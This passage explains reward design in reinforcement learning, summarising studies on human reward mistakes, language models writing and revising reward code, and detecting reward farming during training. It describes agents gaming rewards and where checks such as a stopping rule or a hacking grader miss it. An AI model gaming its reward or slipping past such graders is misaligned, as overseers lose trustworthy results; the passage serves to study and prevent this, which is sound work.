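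Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed 30 people with research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose the algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

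Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward. For 53 percent of participants, that policy performed worse on the task than it should have in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because an agent that leaves for the food risks getting thirsty and receiving −1 per step on the walk back. When choosing values, 83 percent of participants had asked how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time.

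Many participants also chose a reward that suited their own algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward with which the algorithm DDQN kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode during training. With the submitted reward, DDQN kept it fed for 0.2 steps. The count of 15 probably overstates the problem, because a difference of four steps per episode was enough to qualify.

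In a larger computer experiment that supports the general point, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned the task with each. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). Chance differences between runs lower such correlations, but the performance of some rewards clearly depended on the discount factor. In 1,000 further runs, one reward kept the agent fed at least four times as long at 0.8 as at 0.99.

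Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward after watching an agent in two cases. The designer may have learned that the task reward measures the wrong outcome, or may be adjusting a shaping reward that is separate from the task reward. In the DoorKey example, the key bonus needs the repair. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 100 would give an agent that farms the bonus for the whole episode a strong reason to finish, but the 300 extra pick-ups would still add just as much reward.

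### Rewards that a language model writes and revises

Wang and colleagues, whose language model wrote the DoorKey reward that sent an agent in circles, automated this cycle of testing and revising. In their procedure, the language model writes the reward as code, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If the average return is then above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2, the procedure adds a warning about possible farming. If both are below 0.1, it adds a warning that the shaping may be too weak. The language model receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

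The table gives average success rates over about ten runs on a larger version of DoorKey and on KeyCorridor.

| Reward | DoorKey (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Language model's first attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Revised using the results alone | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revised using the results and a general list of common faults | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Revised using the results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
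| Written by a person | 100.0 | 29.2 |

Extra training doesn't explain the improvement. An agent trained with only the task reward, for as many episodes as the whole procedure used, still solved DoorKey less than 5 percent of the time. Much of the gain seems to come from the general list of faults, which includes a warning against rewards that build up at every step. The further gain from specific warnings could be due to chance.

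In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the language model the list of common faults and a complete description of the environment before its first attempt. Revision then brought no statistically reliable improvement with any of the three language models on either task. Choosing the best of three independently written rewards also worked well, with a success rate of 92.3 percent on DoorKey. Telling the language model about common faults in advance is therefore a sensible first step, and it takes less work than several rounds of revision.

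The farming rule can also do harm. Removing it raised the success rate in KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent, though each version had only three runs. Simulated running tasks have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero while returns were around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged farming in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward in response.

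The same stopping rule misses an agent that farms the bonus before reaching the goal. The procedure stops revising the reward once the success rate is high enough, so it would keep the bonus of 0.05 per pick-up if the agent still reached the goal every time. A rule based on episode length would catch this case.

### Confirming that the repair opened no new loop

As a quick first test of a repair, the designer can recompute the return of every saved episode under the new reward and check that looping episodes now score below direct ones. This test can't rule out a new loop, because the saved episodes come from agents trained on the old reward and may not contain it.

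Solving a small version of the task exactly with the repaired reward, as before training, can reveal a new loop. The best policy under the repaired reward should do as well on the task alone as the best policy for the task reward. Booth and colleagues applied this test to the 30 submitted rewards. The test should include difficult layouts, because 25 of those rewards passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

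The designer should then train new agents for at least as long as the final run will last, and repeat this with a second algorithm or different settings. One clean run is weak evidence if farming appears only in some runs. If agents farm a reward in a quarter of runs, there is a 24 percent chance that five runs will all look clean, and about a 6 percent chance that ten will.

Audits also have to continue during the final run, because a changing policy may discover shortcuts that earlier screening missed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) checked its agents' episodes throughout training. When a grader confirmed hacking in an episode, the training code set that episode's reward to zero before comparing it with the others in its group. Confirmed hacking stayed below 2 percent of episodes, although this figure excludes any hacking the grader missed. Setting the reward to zero can limit the damage while a designer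 repairs the reward, but an agent can still earn reward from any loop the grader doesn't recognise.
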